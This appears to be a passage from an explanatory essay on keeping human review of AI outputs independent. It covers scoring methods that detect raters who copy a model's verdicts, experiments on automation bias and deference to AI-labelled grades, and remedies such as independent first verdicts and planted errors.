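Verdicts on two unrelated outputs can match only by chance, so the average score is the rate of agreement minus the rate expected by chance. Two reviewers who pass everything always agree, but their expected rate of chance agreement is also 100%, so they score 0. Suppose half of the outputs are defective and two honest reviewers are each right 90% of the time, with independent errors. They agree on 82% of outputs, compared with 50% expected by chance, so they score 0.32.

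This version fails when raters copy their verdicts. Two raters who paste in the same model's verdicts agree on every output, and if the model flags half of the outputs, each rater scores 0.50, well above the honest reviewers.

### Discounting what a model already predicts

Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, fix this by having the organisation label the outputs with its own model. The second output, used in step 2, must then have the same label from that model as the first, so two copiers match in both steps and score 0.

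Honest reviewers still earn points because they can tell which of the model's flags are wrong. If the model is right 80% of the time, 80% of the outputs it flags are defective, and an honest reviewer flags 74% of all the outputs the model flagged. Two honest reviewers still agree on 82% of these outputs, but they would agree on 62% by chance, so their score is the difference, 0.20.

| Rater and peer | Ordinary score | Score after discounting the model's labels |
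|---|---|---|
| Both honest | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| Both copy the model | 0.50 | 0 |
| One honest, one copying | 0.24 | 0 |

The zeros depend on the copiers' labels being identical to the organisation's. In practice a copier may use another model, or get a different answer from the same one. Zhang and colleagues prove that their score resists every form of cheating if, once the organisation's labels are known, a copier's labels carry almost no further information about the truth or about other copiers' labels. Their own tests contradicted this assumption, since even separate runs of one model stayed correlated after the team accounted for a third run.

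A weaker assumption held up better. It requires only that, after the discount, honest raters' verdicts are more closely related to one another than copiers' verdicts are to each other or to honest raters'. This was generally true when the organisation used the same model as the copiers. But this assumption protects only against simple cheating, where a rater judges some outputs properly and copies or guesses the rest. Someone who reads every output and then blends their own view with the model's could still get a better score than an honest rater.

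For the main experiment, Zhang and colleagues took real ratings of social media comments and of pairs of chatbot answers, and replaced some of the raters with simulated cheaters. Up to 20% copied GPT-4, up to 20% answered at random, and up to 20% nearly always gave the most common label. The table shows how often a randomly chosen original rater scored higher than a randomly chosen cheater, where 50% is no better than chance:

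| Task | Plain agreement | Dawid–Skene | Correlated agreement | With the model's labels discounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful comments | 66% | 81% | 84% | 85% |
| Offensive comments | 80% | 89% | 92% | 94% |
| Toxic comments | 60% | 85% | 89% | 91% |
| Better chatbot answer | 65% | 68% | 70% | 85% |

The discount hardly mattered for the comments but helped a great deal with the chatbot answers. It also made bad results rarer. For the chatbot answers, ordinary correlated agreement scored 43% or less in the least favourable tenth of cheater mixtures, so it tended to rank cheaters above genuine raters. With the discount, the equivalent figure was 77%. When all the cheaters were guessing or repeating the common label, older methods such as Dawid–Skene often did better.

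No real cheaters took part, and some of the original raters may have been cheating. The five models tested are also old. The method depends on people seeing something the model doesn't. If the model in the example were right 98% of the time instead of 80%, two honest reviewers would score only 0.025. An honest reviewer would then need about 1,300 comparisons, up from about 33, for their score to be two standard errors above zero.

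An honest rater who agrees with the model about everything scores the same as a copier. A low score therefore shows that a rater adds little beyond what the organisation could get from the model. That may be a good reason to stop paying for human review of those outputs, but it's weak grounds for accusing someone of cheating.

### Following a verdict on the screen

Raters who never use a chatbot may still defer to the organisation's own AI. Researchers call excessive trust in automated output "automation bias". *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people accept incorrect AI output, from errors of omission, in which they overlook a problem the AI missed. A reviewer makes an error of commission by upholding a false alarm, and an error of omission by letting through a defect that the check passed.

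In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) measured the effect of suggested labels in a preregistered experiment with 410 crowdworkers. The workers labelled themes, such as reasons for getting vaccinated, in excerpts from community conversations. Five people judged each excerpt, either unaided or with suggestions from a language model.

Without suggestions, at least three of the five raters chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had proposed. With GPT-4's suggestions on the screen, at least three chose 81% to 87%, depending on the display. The share that all five chose rose from 8% without suggestions to 38% when the interface had already highlighted them. Raters also took longer with the suggestions, although they may have spent part of the extra time answering a question about how helpful the suggestions were.

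The resulting labels made the model look much better than it was. Schroeder and colleagues scored GPT-4 with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of the model's labels that people also gave with the share of people's labels that the model found. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the majority labels of people who worked unaided and 0.79 against those of people who had seen its suggestions. An organisation that builds a calibration set by having people approve the check's verdicts would overestimate the check's performance in the same way.

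The suggestions also changed what the data appeared to show. Unaided workers found four excerpts in which people said they based vaccine decisions on data, while workers with suggestions found 19. The themes were open to interpretation, so some suggestions may have helped workers notice things that the unaided workers had overlooked. But five workers who approve the same suggestion have not reached that finding independently.

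Planted errors give a clearer measure, because researchers know the displayed verdict is wrong. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) had 12 people with teaching experience score 12 teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities. They scored everything unaided, then saw an LLM judge's scores and reasons, said how far they agreed, and could revise their own scores. The researchers had changed some of the judge's scores by at least two points. In the instructions, they warned participants that the judge could be wrong but did not mention planted errors.

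Although the experts had already watched and scored the videos themselves, they caught only 44% of the 26 valid planted errors and wrongly objected to about 10% of the judge's correct scores. They did better than the physicians in Biro's simulation, who missed two thirds of the faulty drafts. The experts revised few of their own scores, so an error they missed often did no damage.

On the scores the researchers had not changed, seeing the judge's comments cut the experts' average error from 0.87 to 0.73 points. Some of that reduction may be artificial, because the researcher who set the reference scores had also read the comments.

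People may defer to AI less in ordinary professional work than in experiments with crowdworkers. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Many of the nine used people with no stake in the task, such as Mechanical Turk workers guessing whether someone would reoffend. The four that found no evidence all gave experts tasks that matched their work, and evidence of the bias was much weaker in the other studies that did so.

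### When a wrong grade carries an AI label

People may reject a correct verdict because it comes from AI. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* cites experiments by Fiedler and Döpke in which evaluators preferred German thesis texts labelled as human-written to identical ones labelled as AI-generated. By contrast, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, found more deference to AI than to people, but only when the AI's error was harsh.

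Their preregistered experiment randomly assigned 1,339 Greek teachers to one of four versions of a grading task. Each teacher saw a student's exercise with a grade of 5 out of 10, supposedly from either a colleague or an algorithm. The grade was always wrong. In the harsh version, four of the student's five answers were correct and the fair grade was 8. In the lenient version, only one was correct and the fair grade was 2. A list marked every answer as right or wrong, so teachers could work out the fair grade without any special knowledge. They then gave their own grade, and the researchers measured its distance from the fair one:

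| Error in the displayed grade | Average gap, "colleague" | Average gap, "algorithm" | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points too harsh | 1.38 | 1.58 | +0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| 3 points too lenient | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

Goulas and colleagues report that the AI label widened the gap by 22% in the harsh case, after adjusting for teachers' backgrounds, fields and counties. The raw averages differ by 0.20 points, or about 14%. In the lenient case the difference was not statistically significant, but the interval is wide enough to include a sizeable effect in either direction. A combined analysis of both cases did find that the label's effect depended on the direction of the error.

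The teachers left much of the error uncorrected, regardless of who had supposedly made it. When the harsh grade was attributed to a colleague, the average gap was still 1.38 points out of a possible correction of 3. No group graded the exercise without seeing a 5, so the experiment can't show how much of this gap came from the displayed grade. Hiding the AI label might help a little, but people would still be anchored to the grade itself.

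Teachers who considered the grader capable were more likely to let a harsh grade stand, which may explain much of the label's effect. But they gave their opinions of the grader after choosing their own grade, so some may have been justifying that choice. The effect was clear among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees or were confident with technology, but not significant among their counterparts. Goulas and colleagues advise caution about these comparisons because some of the groups' intervals overlap. Organisations should not assume that their most technically confident reviewers will be the most sceptical.

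A harsh grade is like a false alarm in output review. If reviewers behave like these teachers, they will be more willing to uphold a wrong flag from an automated check than the same flag from a colleague. The experiment is less informative about defects that the check missed.

### Getting independent verdicts

The most direct remedy is to have reviewers record a verdict before they see the machine's. This guarantees at least one judgment that the check could not influence, and it lets researchers measure deference. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), a comparison of the US Military Academy with the general public, used this design to identify people who dropped their own answer to follow incorrect AI advice. *EduPanel* also had reviewers judge unaided first, but it had no group that saw the judge's scores from the start, so it can't show how much the order helped.

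Reviewers can also defer to the check after giving their first verdict. In the running example, an independent reviewer would flag about 943 of the 9,075 outputs that the check passed. Only 40 of those would be defective, so the check would be right in 96% of these disagreements. A reviewer who noticed this might sensibly withdraw every flag, and all 50 defects that the check missed would go out. It would be better to keep the first verdicts and give the 943 outputs to a second reviewer who doesn't know what anyone else decided. If the second reviewer had the same error rates and made errors independently of the first, they would confirm 32 of the 40 defects and wrongly block about 90 good outputs.

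Planted errors can reveal which raters copy the automated check, provided they are shown with a wrong verdict from it. An independent rater would catch 80% of planted errors that the check had marked as passed, and one who copies the check half the time would catch 40%. An organisation that planted ten such errors and investigated anyone who caught five or fewer would investigate 83% of these half-time copiers and only 3% of independent raters. The planted errors would have to be as hard to spot as the ones the check really misses, and raters who paste outputs into another chatbot might still catch them and escape detection.

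Planting errors also makes defects less rare. Only about one in 180 of the outputs that the check passed is defective, so a reviewer can go for days without finding anything. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested how expected error rates affect an AI reviewer that could look up facts in AI-written drafts. When 30% of drafts were wrong but the reviewer's instructions put the rate at 3%, it made 7.2 fewer lookups on average. The reviewer caught none of the errors with no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three and all of them with nine. The experiment is not direct evidence about people, but it applies to organisations that use one model to check another.

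Giving raters a general warning is easier than planting errors, but the evidence for it is weaker. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93% of warned participants later reported noticing errors in the AI's advice, compared with 81.6% of unwarned participants. The two groups' estimates of how often the AI was wrong did not differ significantly, and participants who reported noticing errors may still have missed some. The experts in *EduPanel* were also given a warning.

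Organisations can also require reviewers to give reasons. A chatbot can easily supply a general explanation, so the reason should identify something checkable, such as the sentence at fault or the page of the guideline that contradicts it. Reviewers could still paste in a model's citation, so someone would have to check a sample. The teachers in Goulas and colleagues' experiment could see which answers were marked right or wrong, and many still didn't fully correct the grade. It might have helped if they had to write down the number of correct answers before grading, but the experiment did not test that.

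Lighter workloads remove one motive for copying and reduce the fatigue that makes reviewers' standards drift. Goulas and colleagues point out that time pressure and fatigue could increase reliance on AI or prompt stronger independent judgment, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. But cutting the workload may reduce the number of errors caught by less than it seems. A reviewer who independently judges a random half of the outputs that the check passed will catch 20 of the check's 50 misses on average, the same number as one who handles all of them and copies half the verdicts. With the smaller workload, the organisation would also know which outputs nobody had checked.
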